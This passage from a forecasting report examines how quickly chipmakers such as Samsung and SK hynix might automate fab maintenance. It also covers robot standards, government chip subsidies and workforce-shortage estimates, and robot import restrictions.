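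Banks and market researchers mostly forecast how many robots companies will make or sell. JPMorgan expects US production of 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030 and 1.5 million in 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). IDTechEx expects about 1.8 million shipments worldwide in 2036 (Malinga, 2026, *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality*). If both were right, the United States would make most of the world's humanoids, although production is now concentrated in China. Berg Insight expects annual shipments to reach 26 million in 2040 (AZoRobotics, 2026, *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040*), which would require them to nearly double every year after IDTechEx's 2036 figure. The forecasts differ too much for any of them to serve as a baseline, and none of them covers what the robots will be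 able to do.

### Dating the steps

A reasonable starting estimate for the first step is a 50% chance by about 2031. Dextro already does parts of the job, and forecasters expect robots to build computers by 2030, but chipmakers' own trials will take time. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* gives a reason not to choose a much earlier date. It finds that robots that move around by themselves are in commercial use, but that robots aren't yet ready for commercial deployment on most industrial tasks.

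The later steps can be checked against each other. Anyone who gives self-sufficient AI a 50% chance by early 2036 should give a fab that needs few people at least the same chance by then, since a supply chain with no human work would almost certainly include one. To complete its test year by then, the fab has to be running well by early 2035. A new fab on the 36-month schedule would have to start by early 2032, or by spring 2033 if AI and robots shortened the project to about 22 months. Machines that robots can service would need to be available to order from toolmakers at about the same time.

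Chipmakers might convert existing fabs instead, but they would still have to replace or modify thousands of machines. So if by 2033 no chipmaker has ordered such machines for a whole fab or begun a conversion on that scale, a forecaster should sharply lower the odds of reaching self-sufficiency through robots by 2036.

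## Reading the automation plans of companies

Samsung and SK hynix both plan to have autonomous factories by 2030. If they mean fabs with almost no human work, forecasters should expect such fabs years earlier than the robot trials suggest. If they mean fabs where software makes most decisions and technicians still open the machines, forecasts based on those trials can stay roughly as they are. Companies seldom say which they mean, so readers have to infer it from the details of the plans.

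### What to look for in a plan

For each plan, a reader should write down what the company promises and by when, which plants the plan covers, what the company means by "autonomous", how much money and staff it has assigned, and what it has already installed. Installed equipment is the strongest evidence, because a company can quietly drop everything else.

Samsung (2026) announced in March that it would turn all its manufacturing operations into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. The table applies these checks to the announcement.

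| Check | Samsung's announcement of March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise | AI at every stage from incoming materials to shipment, by 2030 |
| Plants | All of them, worldwide, with no chip fab named |
| Meaning of "autonomous" | AI agents plan and carry out decisions on production, maintenance and logistics; no limit on the number of workers |
| Money and staff | No figures |
| Installed so far | Robots arriving "progressively", with no numbers |

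Samsung also makes phones, televisions and home appliances. It published the plan just before a mobile-phone trade show and presented the technology as an extension of the AI in its phones. Samsung could make a lot of progress on this plan without removing any technicians from its fabs, so the announcement is weak evidence about chipmaking.

### Samsung's chip plants

Samsung's goal for its chip plants is older and more ambitious. *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* (SemiMedia, January 2024) reported that the company wanted fully unmanned chip factories by 2030. The first part of the plan was a sensing system that monitors production and can automatically correct uneven plasma.

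Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* attributes the same news to DigiTimes, which took it from the Korean newspaper ETNews. Many of the June 2026 stories about Samsung's unmanned fabs also go back to ETNews, so five articles about the 2030 goal may all rely on one source.

Samsung's most impressive results come from packaging. *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency*, by Tsai and Lin, reports that converted lines needed 85% fewer production staff and had 90% fewer equipment failures, while overall equipment efficiency at least roughly doubled. These figures date from 2023. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026) repeats them and rightly warns that they apply only to the packaging lines Samsung has converted.

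Even for packaging, the figures need careful reading. Overall equipment efficiency normally means the share of a machine's theoretical output that it delivers as good products. It can't exceed 100%, so a line that doubled it must have started at 50% or less. A fab that already keeps its machines busy has much less to gain. An 85% cut in workers also leaves 15 of every 100, which is far from "labor-free" unless those 15 work somewhere else.

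In June 2026, ETNews reported that Samsung was running a platform that shares live process data with more than 60 companies, mainly equipment suppliers. According to Clubic, Samsung used to keep even error codes inside the fab for security reasons, so a supplier had to send a technician to investigate a breakdown. Suppliers can now diagnose breakdowns remotely. This is real progress because the platform is in use, but someone still has to go to the machine to replace the part.

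The fab-robot team is at an earlier stage. Samsung started it as a task force in late 2025 and made it permanent on 1 September 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Many of its members had worked at an equipment research institute that Samsung downsized in 2024, so the team has some experience. The team will probably start with maintenance. A separate office in Samsung's consumer division is developing general-purpose humanoids to sell, and news about those robots isn't evidence of progress in fabs.

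TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that Samsung now requires suppliers to include AI agents in newly ordered equipment. A purchasing condition is better evidence of a company's plans than a strategy announcement, because a supplier that ignores it may lose the order. But this condition concerns software, and a requirement that robots be able to open and clean the machines would matter far more to the forecast.

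In 2025, NVIDIA announced that a Samsung "AI factory" would use more than 50,000 NVIDIA graphics processors for chip manufacturing. The term refers to a computing installation, not a plant that makes chips, and the announcement doesn't show how many processors Samsung has installed.

### Did a labour dispute cause the plan?

In spring 2026, nearly 48,000 Samsung memory-chip workers prepared for an 18-day strike over bonuses (Business Today, *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop*). Samsung averted it by agreeing to put 10.5% of its semiconductor operating profit into special bonuses. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) presents automation as the company's response.

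The dispute can't have prompted Samsung's goal, which was already in the news in January 2024, but it could have made the company more eager to reach it. Samsung's official reasons are efficiency and quality, according to Clubic. No one has published an internal document or a budget change that would show whether the dispute had this effect.

The bonus itself gives Samsung little reason to automate. If the bonus pool is a fixed share of profit, employing fewer people doesn't make it smaller, and each remaining worker gets more. Automating would still save Samsung wages and give it some protection against strikes.

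The protection could be valuable. An analyst quoted by Business Today said that a one-day action in April reportedly cut output during the affected shift by 58% in Samsung's foundry (contract chipmaking) fabs and by 18% in its memory fabs. If those losses had continued for 18 days, the foundry fabs would have lost about 10.4 days of output, or 2.9% of a year's total, and the memory fabs about 3.2 days, or 0.9%. The total losses could have been larger, because maintenance would have piled up and fabs take time to recover. One consultant estimates that even a fab making older, 28-nanometre chips might need two weeks to return to full production after a seven-day strike.

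Clubic attributes the difference between the two figures to the greater automation of the memory fabs. That is plausible, but a larger share of the foundry workers may have joined the action. Output during a single shift is also weak evidence of how long a fab can run without people, since technicians can postpone a cleaning for a day but not for a month. If a longer strike happens, output in its second and third weeks will be some of the best evidence of how much human work a fab still needs.

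### SK hynix

At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Do Seungyong, who runs SK hynix's digital transformation division, said the company would build an autonomous fab by 2030. ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 추진* (2026) describes this as a factory that learns and makes decisions by itself, so that new designs reach mass production much faster. A fab with hundreds of technicians on site could still meet that definition.

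SK hynix's plan has three parts: AI that supports or makes engineering decisions, robots and smarter transport, and a digital twin, which is a simulation kept in step with the real fab. Reports differ on how far the first part goes. *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) says the AI will help people decide, while *SK하이닉스 “엔비디아와 자율형 팹 구축”* (김, 2026) says the aim is to automate the engineers' judgement as well. SK hynix wants the robots to supply parts, handle chemicals and help maintain equipment, according to *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언* (김, 2026).

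Do also claimed that AI had cut processing times by more than half in areas such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis. He was talking about the decision-making AI, so he probably meant the time engineers spend on analysis rather than the time technicians spend inside a machine. The distinction makes a big difference to output. In the earlier example, maintenance stopped a chamber for 10% of the time, and halving that downtime allowed 5.6% more wafers. If diagnosis takes up a fifth of the downtime, halving the diagnosis alone would allow only about 1.1% more. SK hynix also expects to hold about 30% fewer spare parts, which would save money but wouldn't increase chip output unless the right part was also in stock more often.

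SK hynix is already testing AI agents on packaging and test lines in Cheongju and expects to finish by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. It has reportedly tied the performance targets of employees who approve new equipment to successful use of the AI software. That suggests management is serious, but it also gives those employees a reason to report success, so a forecaster should ask for the lines' output and yield as well as the number of agents approved.

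SK hynix will also install 250 servers with 2,000 Nvidia graphics processors at Cheongju, according to The Elec's sources. The servers would run the digital twin and the company's AI agents. If each processor costs $50,000, including its share of the server, the system would cost about $100 million.

Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) reports that in August the company's board approved about $38 billion through 2031 for plants in Yongin and Cheongju. The computing system would cost about 0.3% of that. Robots and redesigned equipment could add far more to the automation budget, but SK hynix's main commitment so far is to build more plants.

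### TSMC, Intel, Micron and ASML

TSMC describes more modest plans than Samsung does. The "intelligent fab" in TSMC's annual report for 2024 still has engineers in it. Clubic says TSMC and Intel also want autonomous fabs by about 2030, but cites no source. A planner should find the date in the companies' own documents before using it in a forecast.

Micron is involved in the shared work on robot charging described below, so it probably wants more mobile robots in its fabs. Its involvement doesn't show how many it wants or for which jobs.

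ASML publishes targets for the number of EUV machines it can build. Assessing automation also requires knowing how many hours of work go into each machine, at ASML and at Zeiss. If ASML builds 30% more machines with 30% more people, that helps chip supply but is not evidence that the work has become easier to automate.

### AI developers and cloud companies

Designing a chip is a very different commitment from owning a fab. OpenAI's Jalapeño is well past the announcement stage, since chips have been manufactured. But other companies' factories make it, as they make the chips that Google and Amazon design, so it doesn't add to the world's capacity to make AI chips.

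If an AI company announces its own fab, the reader should look for a site with permits and power, a licensed or proven manufacturing process, experienced engineers and an order for EUV machines. The order is the hardest of these to fake. A leading-edge fab announced late in 2026 with no machines on order should add almost nothing to a forecast for 2028, given ASML's waiting times.

An assessment should also list existing robots and data-centre parts separately from planned ones. Foxconn has a handful of humanoid robots in Houston and plans to deliver server modules from there in 2027. A cloud company that orders modules buys them from another company's factory, and only that factory's labour records could show whether machines or people do the work.

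### Why robots in fabs need standards

A maintenance robot needs instructions for where to stand, how to signal a machine to release a door and where to find the right part. Without a common standard, engineers have to work these out for each pair of robot and machine. A fab with five types of robot and 40 models of machine could need up to 200 separate connections. If all of them followed one standard, it would need 45, one for each type of robot and one for each model of machine.

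SEMI is trying to write such standards. Its Korean working group on autonomous fabs has two subgroups, according to Shim's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*. One deals with maintenance, starting with robots that carry parts and the packaging for those parts. The other is standardising the codes on parts so that machines can identify them. Samsung and SK hynix each sent five to seven engineers to early meetings, according to the software supplier Cimetrix, which also took part.

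Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* that more than 97% of the logistics for machine parts isn't designed for robots, so a robot that can fit a seal perfectly still needs a person to unpack the seal. The white paper lists eight areas that need standards, including equipment that robots can service, modular machines and cleanliness.

The association also surveyed 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix in July and August 2025. On average, they expected the automation of preventive maintenance to take 8.23 years, and about half said ten years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. The average implies a date of late 2033. If half said ten years, the others averaged about 6.5 years, which implies early 2032. Even the more optimistic half's average is therefore too late for the 2030 targets of Samsung and SK hynix, if those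 targets include maintenance.

Shim presents the eight years as a gap between recognising the need for standards and deploying the automation. The figure appears to be the same survey result, in which case it is a forecast by 79 people rather than a measured delay. It is still useful because the respondents know the work and some are employed by the companies that set the 2030 targets.

SEMI's argument that the remaining problem is interoperability rather than technology is only partly convincing. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* reports that 87.3% of respondents in the survey named equipment not designed for automation as an obstacle, and it describes current use as "isolated pilot projects". But robots still struggle with cables and connectors even on test trays where the designers control everything. Standards would make a capable robot cheaper to deploy in many fabs, but they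 won't make robots reliable at handling parts. SEMI is also a standards association, so it has a reason to emphasise standards.

Individual standards have more precise timetables than the companies' plans do. According to SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2026), a Korean committee started work in July 2026 on a safety guideline for mobile robots in fabs, including those with arms. It plans a first draft by March 2027 and approval by October 2029, and rates the work "Extremely Difficult".

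*삼성전자, 용인 360조 투자 청사진 공개* (조, 2026) reports that Samsung hopes to start the first line at its planned Yongin site, also in October 2029. Machines that take 12 to 18 months to arrive and about four months to set up would have to be ordered by mid-2028 at the latest. Equipment makers who want to design for the final version of the guideline would therefore be too late for that line, although suppliers could work from a draft, and companies can use robots without the guideline, as some already do.

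A Japanese task force is working on communication between maintenance robots, machines and factory software. SEMI's *Task Force Organization Form (TFOF)* (2025) dates the group's formation to December 2025. The group's first document could be ready in December 2026, but it will be a guide that describes the concept and suggests later specifications, so a toolmaker couldn't build a robot interface from it alone.

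Robot charging is a smaller problem that the companies may solve sooner. In November 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reported that the three memory makers were working on common charging standards for mobile robots. A fab that buys robots from several makers may need a different charger for each brand, which takes up expensive clean-room space and makes it harder to change supplier.

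EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026) describes talks among working-level staff about batteries, chargers, connections and battery management. No specification or schedule has been approved, so "alliance" may be too strong a word. The talks suggest that all three companies expect to use more mobile robots, but a common charger would not help those robots open an etcher.

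### More chips, better yield or lower wages

A plan's purpose affects the forecast as much as its date does. The table compares the effects of different kinds of success on the fab from the earlier example, which finishes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each and a yield of 70%. The sizes of the improvements are assumptions.

| Aim | Example of success | Working chips a month | Best evidence |
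|---|---|---|---|
| Current fab | None | 420,000 | |
| More wafers | 5% more from the same machines | 441,000 | Wafers per machine per month |
| Better yield | Yield rises from 70% to 75% | 450,000 | Share of chips that work |
| Lower labour cost | 30% fewer hours of human work | 420,000 | Hours worked, including contractors' |
| Protection against strikes | Production continues during a strike | 420,000 in a normal month | Output during a stoppage |

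SK hynix mainly wants more output. In June it moved up the timetable for its Yongin site by 12 years and warned that even this wouldn't meet expected demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Do likewise said that new fabs alone weren't enough. Yield is a second aim, since the company counts AI-driven yield improvements in employees' performance reviews. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) also links the charging work to higher productivity in existing fabs.

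Samsung's aims are harder to separate. Its March plan lists quality, efficiency and productivity, while the packaging results include a large cut in staff and better use of machines. Given the union dispute, Samsung may also want to keep production going during a strike. STMicroelectronics seems more interested in replacing labour, since its head of manufacturing measures humanoids by the number of shifts they replace.

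A forecaster should give more weight to plans aimed at output or yield when forecasting chip supply, and to plans aimed at saving labour when forecasting how many people a fab needs. If chipmakers put robots first in the jobs that slow production, they could make several per cent more chips by 2030 and still employ most of their technicians. If demand weakened, the extra chips would be worth less, and saving wages might become the stronger reason to keep automating.

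The table compares the targets with the evidence for them. ASML's is an output target, and for Intel it is only a reported one.

| Company | Target | Evidence so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030; unmanned chip plants by 2030 in press reports | Automated packaging lines; data sharing with over 60 companies; a fab-robot team | Results for maintenance in a wafer fab, a budget and interim targets |
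| SK hynix | Autonomous fab by 2030 | AI agents on trial in packaging and testing; a claimed 50% cut in some processing times; 2,000 graphics processors planned | A definition that covers staffing, and measured gains in output |
| TSMC | An "intelligent fab" that supports engineers | Automated wafer transport; AI for inspection and process control | A confirmed date, if it has one, and progress on physical maintenance |
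| Intel | Autonomous fab by about 2030, according to Clubic | Staff took part in the maintenance survey | Confirmation from Intel |
| Micron | Common charging for fab robots, no date | Working-level talks | A specification, and the number and tasks of its robots |
| ASML | 30% more EUV capacity in 2027 | Capacity for around 65 machines in 2026 | Hours of human work per machine, including suppliers' |
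| OpenAI | Its own AI chip, made by others | Manufactured and tested chips | Any addition to manufacturing capacity |

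## Reading the industrial plans of governments

Governments affect how fast chipmakers can automate, because they subsidise fabs, fund worker training and decide which machines companies may import or export. A reader should ask whether a plan funds factory automation, what workforce it assumes, which years it covers and whether it accounts for the possibility that AI could change how fast companies add capacity. Governments usually publish budgets and dates but rarely discuss how AI might speed up fab construction or chip production, even when the purpose of the plan is to make chips for AI.

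### The United States

The main US programme is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds both factories and research. In a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the act's research programmes, two Democratic members of Congress point out that the act names the automation of "maintenance of semiconductor machinery" as a research area (Lofgren and Stevens, 2025). Maintenance is the hardest work in a fab for robots to do.

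In January 2025 the US government awarded $285 million to SMART USA, an institute set up to develop digital twins for chip factories. Other contributions were to bring the total to more than $1 billion, according to NIST. Within five years, the SMART USA Institute (2025) aimed to cut development and manufacturing costs by 40%, shorten process development by 35%, raise yield by 40% and train more than 110,000 workers. If the yield target means a relative increase, it can't apply to a fab whose yield is already above about 71%, because a 40% increase would take it past 100%.

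By December 2025 NIST had decided to end the award. Lofgren and Stevens complain that NIST now works more like a venture capital fund, backing riskier research in return for equity and intellectual property. They think this suits start-ups better than leading chipmakers. They belong to the opposition party, but the later awards partly fit their description, since the government is taking equity stakes.

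The US government is still funding semiconductor research. CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors* reports 19 recent grants from a $10 billion fund. The four awards announced in October 2026 are for power electronics and purer quartz. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* describes seven earlier awards, worth up to $874 million, in areas including photonics, packaging and AI memory. Automated maintenance isn't among the subjects reported for either group.

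The factory subsidies are more favourable to existing plants. In October the Commerce Department let GlobalFoundries redirect up to $955 million of its award, largely to modernise and expand its sites in New York and Vermont, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. The company will also run two new fabs in New York that Japan is financing under a trade agreement, and expects the first to open in 2029.

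Each new fab should eventually process 900,000 wafers a year, and the two together should create "more than 1,000" manufacturing jobs. That is about 7 jobs per 1,000 wafers a month, compared with 34 in TSMC's plan for Kumamoto. Better automation could explain the difference, but staff already at the site may do part of the work, and contractors may be counted among the 27,000 "construction and ecosystem jobs" in the same announcement. A training college would need a breakdown of the jobs before planning any courses.

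*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report of the President, collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP over ten years, ranging from about 1% to 45%. It also cites a calculation in which AI that could do every human task would raise growth to 45% a year, but it largely leaves such AI out of its scope. The chapter expects tax changes to raise investment by 7–10%, partly in chip manufacturing, but doesn't discuss AI or robots building and running the fabs. A planner can't get a growth rate for chip capacity from it.

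### Testing a forecast of the worker shortage

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) is a much-quoted forecast of the US chip workforce, with calculations by the consultancy Oxford Economics. It projects that by 2030 the industry will be short of 67,100 technical workers, made up of 26,400 technicians, 27,300 engineers and 13,400 computer scientists.

The method is simple enough to redo by hand. Oxford Economics assumes that employment grows by 4.2% a year, from 345,000 in 2023 to about 460,000 in 2030. It divides the jobs into occupations using fixed shares. In manufacturing, for example, half are technicians and a fifth are engineers. This gives 118,000 technicians in 2023 and 160,600 in 2030, or 42,600 new jobs. About 11% of technicians leave the occupation each year, so the industry must also replace 91,700 of them. The shortage is then

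(new jobs + replacements) × gap rate.

The gap rate comes from the whole US economy, not the chip industry. US colleges produce about 55,800 graduates a year in relevant technician subjects, and employers have about 69,400 openings for them, so 20% of the openings have no graduate to fill them. Applying that rate to 134,300 openings in the chip industry gives a gap of 26,400. For engineers, the rate is 39% and there are 69,000 openings.

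The headline claim that 58% of new jobs may go unfilled is misleading. The shortage includes replacement openings as well as new jobs, but the 58% is the shortage divided by new jobs alone. The shortage is 28% of all 237,800 technical openings. The method also assumes that each opening needs one graduate, although fabs hire some technicians straight from high school.

The calculation doesn't include automation. Holding the shares fixed amounts to assuming that robots won't reduce the need for technicians relative to other staff. To see how much this matters, suppose technicians spend half their hours on maintenance and robots take over 30% of those hours by 2030. Both numbers are assumptions, since the forecast doesn't break down technicians' time. The industry would then need about 136,500 technicians in 2030, 15% fewer than forecast, and new jobs would fall from 42,600 to 18,500. The number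 of replacements would stay the same, because the forecast calculates it from the 2023 workforce.

The effect on the shortage depends on the supply of workers. The original method keeps the gap rate at 20%, which implies that the number of technicians joining the industry falls along with the number of jobs. The last column below shows the effect if the industry can still recruit the 107,900 technicians implied by the original forecast.

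| Cut in maintenance hours by 2030 | Technicians needed in 2030 | Openings, 2023–2030 | Shortage at a 20% gap rate | Shortage with unchanged recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160,600 | 134,300 | 26,400 | 26,400 |
| 10% | 152,600 | 126,300 | 24,800 | 18,400 |
| 30% | 136,500 | 110,200 | 21,700 | 2,300 |
| 60% | 112,400 | 86,100 | 16,900 | Surplus of 21,800 |

If recruitment stays the same, a 30% cut almost removes the shortage. The true figure probably lies between the last two columns, because some students would choose another trade if chipmakers advertised fewer jobs. The table also slightly overstates the effect of fab robots, since about one in eight of the manufacturing jobs is at a toolmaker rather than a fab.

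For 2030, the 10% row is the most realistic. Robots have only just started to maintain chambers, and on average, respondents to SEMI's survey expected automated maintenance to arrive in late 2033. The growth assumption matters at least as much. In the forecast's low-growth case, employment rises by 2.1% a year, which would mean about 20,000 new technician jobs if the mix of occupations stayed the same. This slower growth would reduce openings by nearly as much as a 30% cut in maintenance hours.

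Fewer hours per wafer doesn't necessarily mean fewer technicians, either. The White House chapter discusses Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it. This happens with labour if AI makes workers more productive, the savings lower prices, and demand for the product grows faster than the labour per unit falls. Chipmakers that can't meet demand for AI memory would probably use freed technicians to run more machines. Even if they did cut jobs, 91,700 technicians will leave anyway, so the industry could shrink its workforce by hiring fewer replacements rather than dismissing people.

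Engineers are harder to plan for than technicians because they spend four to ten years in higher education, while nearly 80% of technician graduates take courses of six months to two years. A college can adjust a technician course as results come in from the fabs, but a student who began an engineering degree this autumn is already committed until about 2030. AI already does some of engineers' desk work. If it let five engineers do the work of six by 2030, the industry would need about 20,000 fewer of them, and with unchanged recruitment the shortage would fall from 27,300 to about 7,000.

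### China, South Korea, Japan and the European Union

Other governments combine chip subsidies with general programmes for AI in factories. The amounts below aren't directly comparable, because some include private investment as well as public money.

| | Money | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in its third state chip fund | 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications in manufacturing | 2027 |
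| South Korea | 800 trillion won ($518 billion) from Samsung and SK hynix | Four new fabs in the southwest | None given |
| Japan | About 1.7 trillion yen committed to Rapidus by 2025 | Mass production of 2-nanometre chips | 2027 |
| European Union | €43 billion, public and private | 20% of world chip production | 2030 |

China treats factory automation as a national goal. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, called for AI devices and agents to reach 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The "AI plus manufacturing" plan followed in January 2026, with the targets in the table. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also prioritizes AI in industry and self-reliance in chips and machine tools. But a count of agents is as weak a measure as Lam's count of tool types, because a factory could reach its target with software that writes shift reports, without saving any hours of work inside a machine.

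In 2025, South Korea's industry ministry started M.AX, an alliance for AI in manufacturing. It aims to add more than 100 trillion won of value by 2030, which is a better target than a count of AI agents, though AI's contribution will be hard to separate from ordinary growth. The chip hub is a separate plan. Kim (2026), in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, reports that Samsung and SK hynix will build two fabs each. The president announced the plan with the companies' chairmen, partly because the government wants to develop regions outside Seoul.

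SK hynix's chairman said the project would need large sites, power, water and skilled workers, but the announcement didn't include a number of workers. He said his company's cluster near Seoul took nine years to establish. If the new hub takes as long, it will open around mid-2035, after the average date SEMI's respondents gave for automated maintenance. A forecast of its workforce based on today's fabs could therefore be badly wrong. The president called "physical AI", which includes robots, one of three pillars of growth, and officials expect it to increase demand for chips. Kim reports no estimate of how much physical AI might speed up construction of the fabs.

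Japan has made a more specific bet on automated production. Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022, is building a leading-edge fab on Hokkaido, and its main promise to customers is speed. It plans to process wafers one at a time, whereas other fabs handle some steps in batches. It also plans to automate packaging and to use the data from each wafer to improve the process.

Shorter cycle times would be valuable if Rapidus achieved them. In the earlier 36-month example, halving the time wafers spend in the fab would shorten the yield ramp from 12 months to 7.5. That would save more time than faster analysis of the results could. Rapidus is one of the few government-funded projects that could change how fast capacity comes into use, but it has yet to show that its method works in mass production. Japan's government should ask for measured cycle times and yields before treating the project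 as a model for other fabs.

The EU's first Chips Act took effect in 2023. Two years later, the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe was on course for about 11.7% of the world chip market in 2030, short of the 20% target. The European Commission began consulting on a revision in September 2025. For automation, the most important issue in the revision is which plants can receive subsidies.

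### Subsidies for new plants and old ones

Tom's Hardware reports that many of STMicroelectronics' older fabs can't get money under the Chips Act because it mainly supports "first-of-a-kind" projects. The condition has a sensible purpose, since without it governments might pay companies to add capacity they would have added anyway, or bid against each other for the same kind of plant.

Subsidizing only new plants can also make the more expensive option cheaper for the company. Suppose a chipmaker could add 1,000 wafers a month by spending €80 million on robots and newer controls in an old fab, or €100 million on part of a new one. Without a subsidy, it would choose the old fab. If a government pays 30% of the cost of new plants only, the new one costs the company €70 million, and it will probably build that instead. The government would then have spent €30 million, and the same added capacity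 would have cost €20 million more in total.

In 2024 the Commission approved €2 billion of Italian aid for STMicroelectronics' new silicon carbide plant in Catania, whereas a hundred humanoid robots for the company's old fabs would cost about €7.5 million before installation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new plant will make a type of chip that an old fab couldn't make even with the robots. The Act also allows aid for "substantially upgraded" plants if they bring an innovation that Europe lacks. A company could argue that the first fab to use robots for maintenance meets that test, but replacing a few loading jobs with humanoids probably wouldn't.

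US rules are more neutral between old and new plants. The GlobalFoundries award pays for work on existing sites, and the tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying investment immediately. A robot for a 30-year-old fab should qualify as easily as a robot for a new one. The EU could get a similar result by paying for measured gains in output or yield, whatever the age of the plant.

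### Controls on chipmaking machines and bans on robots

The United States restricted exports of important chipmaking equipment and AI chips to China in October 2022, then tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to the White House. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Chinese fabs can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each exposure adds steps that require machine time and maintenance. Robots could do more of that maintenance, but they would not make up for the lack of EUV machines.

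The controls also affect how tools are serviced. Since 2022, US rules have restricted Americans' support for advanced Chinese fabs, and toolmakers withdrew staff from some of them. Automating maintenance requires more help from the toolmaker than ordinary repairs do, so a Chinese fab with US etchers may have to work out by itself how to connect them to robots.

In the longer term, export controls could speed up automation in China, because Chinese toolmakers are designing replacements for foreign machines and could make them easy for robots to service from the start. Tom's Hardware describes China's newest fabs as highly automated already. Export controls will slow automation in China's most advanced fabs for some years, but they have much less effect on fabs that make older chips with Chinese tools.

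US restrictions on robots work against American fabs. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise such devices before they can be sold, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots. *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), by the US law firm Mintz, explains that the restriction depends on where a robot is made, so a new humanoid from Italy would presumably be covered too, although The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* describes it as a ban on Chinese robots. Older models can still be sold, and the Department of War can approve exceptions.

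The rule soon caused a problem for Intel. Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots* reported that the ban could cover the automated guided vehicles that carry materials between machines in Intel's chip fab. Intel told the FCC that no suitable American replacement existed and that changing the fleet could take years, according to The Vanguard USA's *FCC grants Intel one-year waiver for fab robot vehicles* (2026), which relied on other outlets' accounts. Without a waiver, Intel might have been unable to change the vehicles' software or parts. The FCC granted a one-year waiver on 22 October to avoid disrupting chip supply, as Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports. Intel will need another solution by October 2027.

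Six days after the waiver, President Trump signed the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation that treats imports of these goods as a threat to national security. It sets no tariffs yet. Officials must report on talks with trading partners by about 26 April 2027, and Trump could then impose tariffs or quotas. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that he could also start a programme to encourage investment in US production, and that the proclamation says domestic makers can't meet the country's needs.

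For a fab, a ban on new models matters more than a tariff. A 25% tariff would add about $19,000 to the price of a $75,000 robot, which is little compared with the value of the wafers the robot could save or ruin. If a ban prevents a fab from buying a suitable robot, the fab has to keep using people. American robot makers want federal help against subsidised Chinese rivals, according to Semafor's *US government to meet with robot makers as China competition intensifies*. But restrictions will affect fabs well before new robot factories can supply them.

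### Planning for gradual or fast automation

Evidence from fabs favours planning for gradual automation until at least 2030, because the machines already in use will need technicians for years. Governments are also slow to change their plans. The US took eight months to select and fund its digital-twin institute, and less than a year to cancel it.

Too few technicians would also cost more than too many. If a government spent $20,000 each on training 500 people whom a fab turned out not to need, it would waste $10 million, and the trainees would also lose time and earnings. If a shortage instead raised machine downtime from 10% to 12%, a fab built to TSMC's original plan for Arizona would lose about 2.2% of its $3.6 billion yearly revenue, or $80 million.

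The argument for planning on fast automation is that some decisions last far longer than a training course. The Newport fab, for example, has been in use since the 1980s. If robots can do most maintenance by 2033, South Korea's new hub will need people for this work for little or none of its working life. AI has also improved faster at some tasks than expert panels expected. If robots did the same, a country whose fabs had no room for them would be at a disadvantage. That disadvantage would be more serious if growth compounded, as Forethought warns it could, but this would happen only once machines could expand the whole supply chain.

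Governments can use different assumptions for different decisions. They can fund technician training on the assumption that automation will be gradual, and review the number of places each year. Sites, power connections and building layouts should allow for fast automation, because leaving space behind the machines costs little before construction, and adding it later is expensive. Robot-ready equipment is worth a subsidy in old fabs as well as new ones.

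However fast a government expects automation to advance, it should make companies report maintenance hours per wafer, including contractors' hours, as a condition of aid. Officials could then replace the assumption that technicians spend half their time on maintenance with a measurement, and they would see a fall in the need for technicians before it appeared in job advertisements.

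## Checking what existing scenarios say about hardware

A government that wants to prepare for both gradual and fast automation can write its own scenarios or start from published ones. Published scenarios save a lot of work, but they all contain assumptions about chips and factories, which are easy to miss in a story about presidents and AI companies. Five questions help to find these assumptions.

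1. Does computing power grow by assumption, or through a process that the scenario describes?
2. Who builds and repairs the fabs and data centres?
3. How many robots exist, and when?
4. Which suppliers limit growth?
5. Does anyone in the scenario make a decision about manufacturing?

A reader should write down the passage or number that supports each answer. They should read the whole document before saying something is missing, because scenario writers often put their hardware calculations in footnotes and appendices.

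### AI 2027

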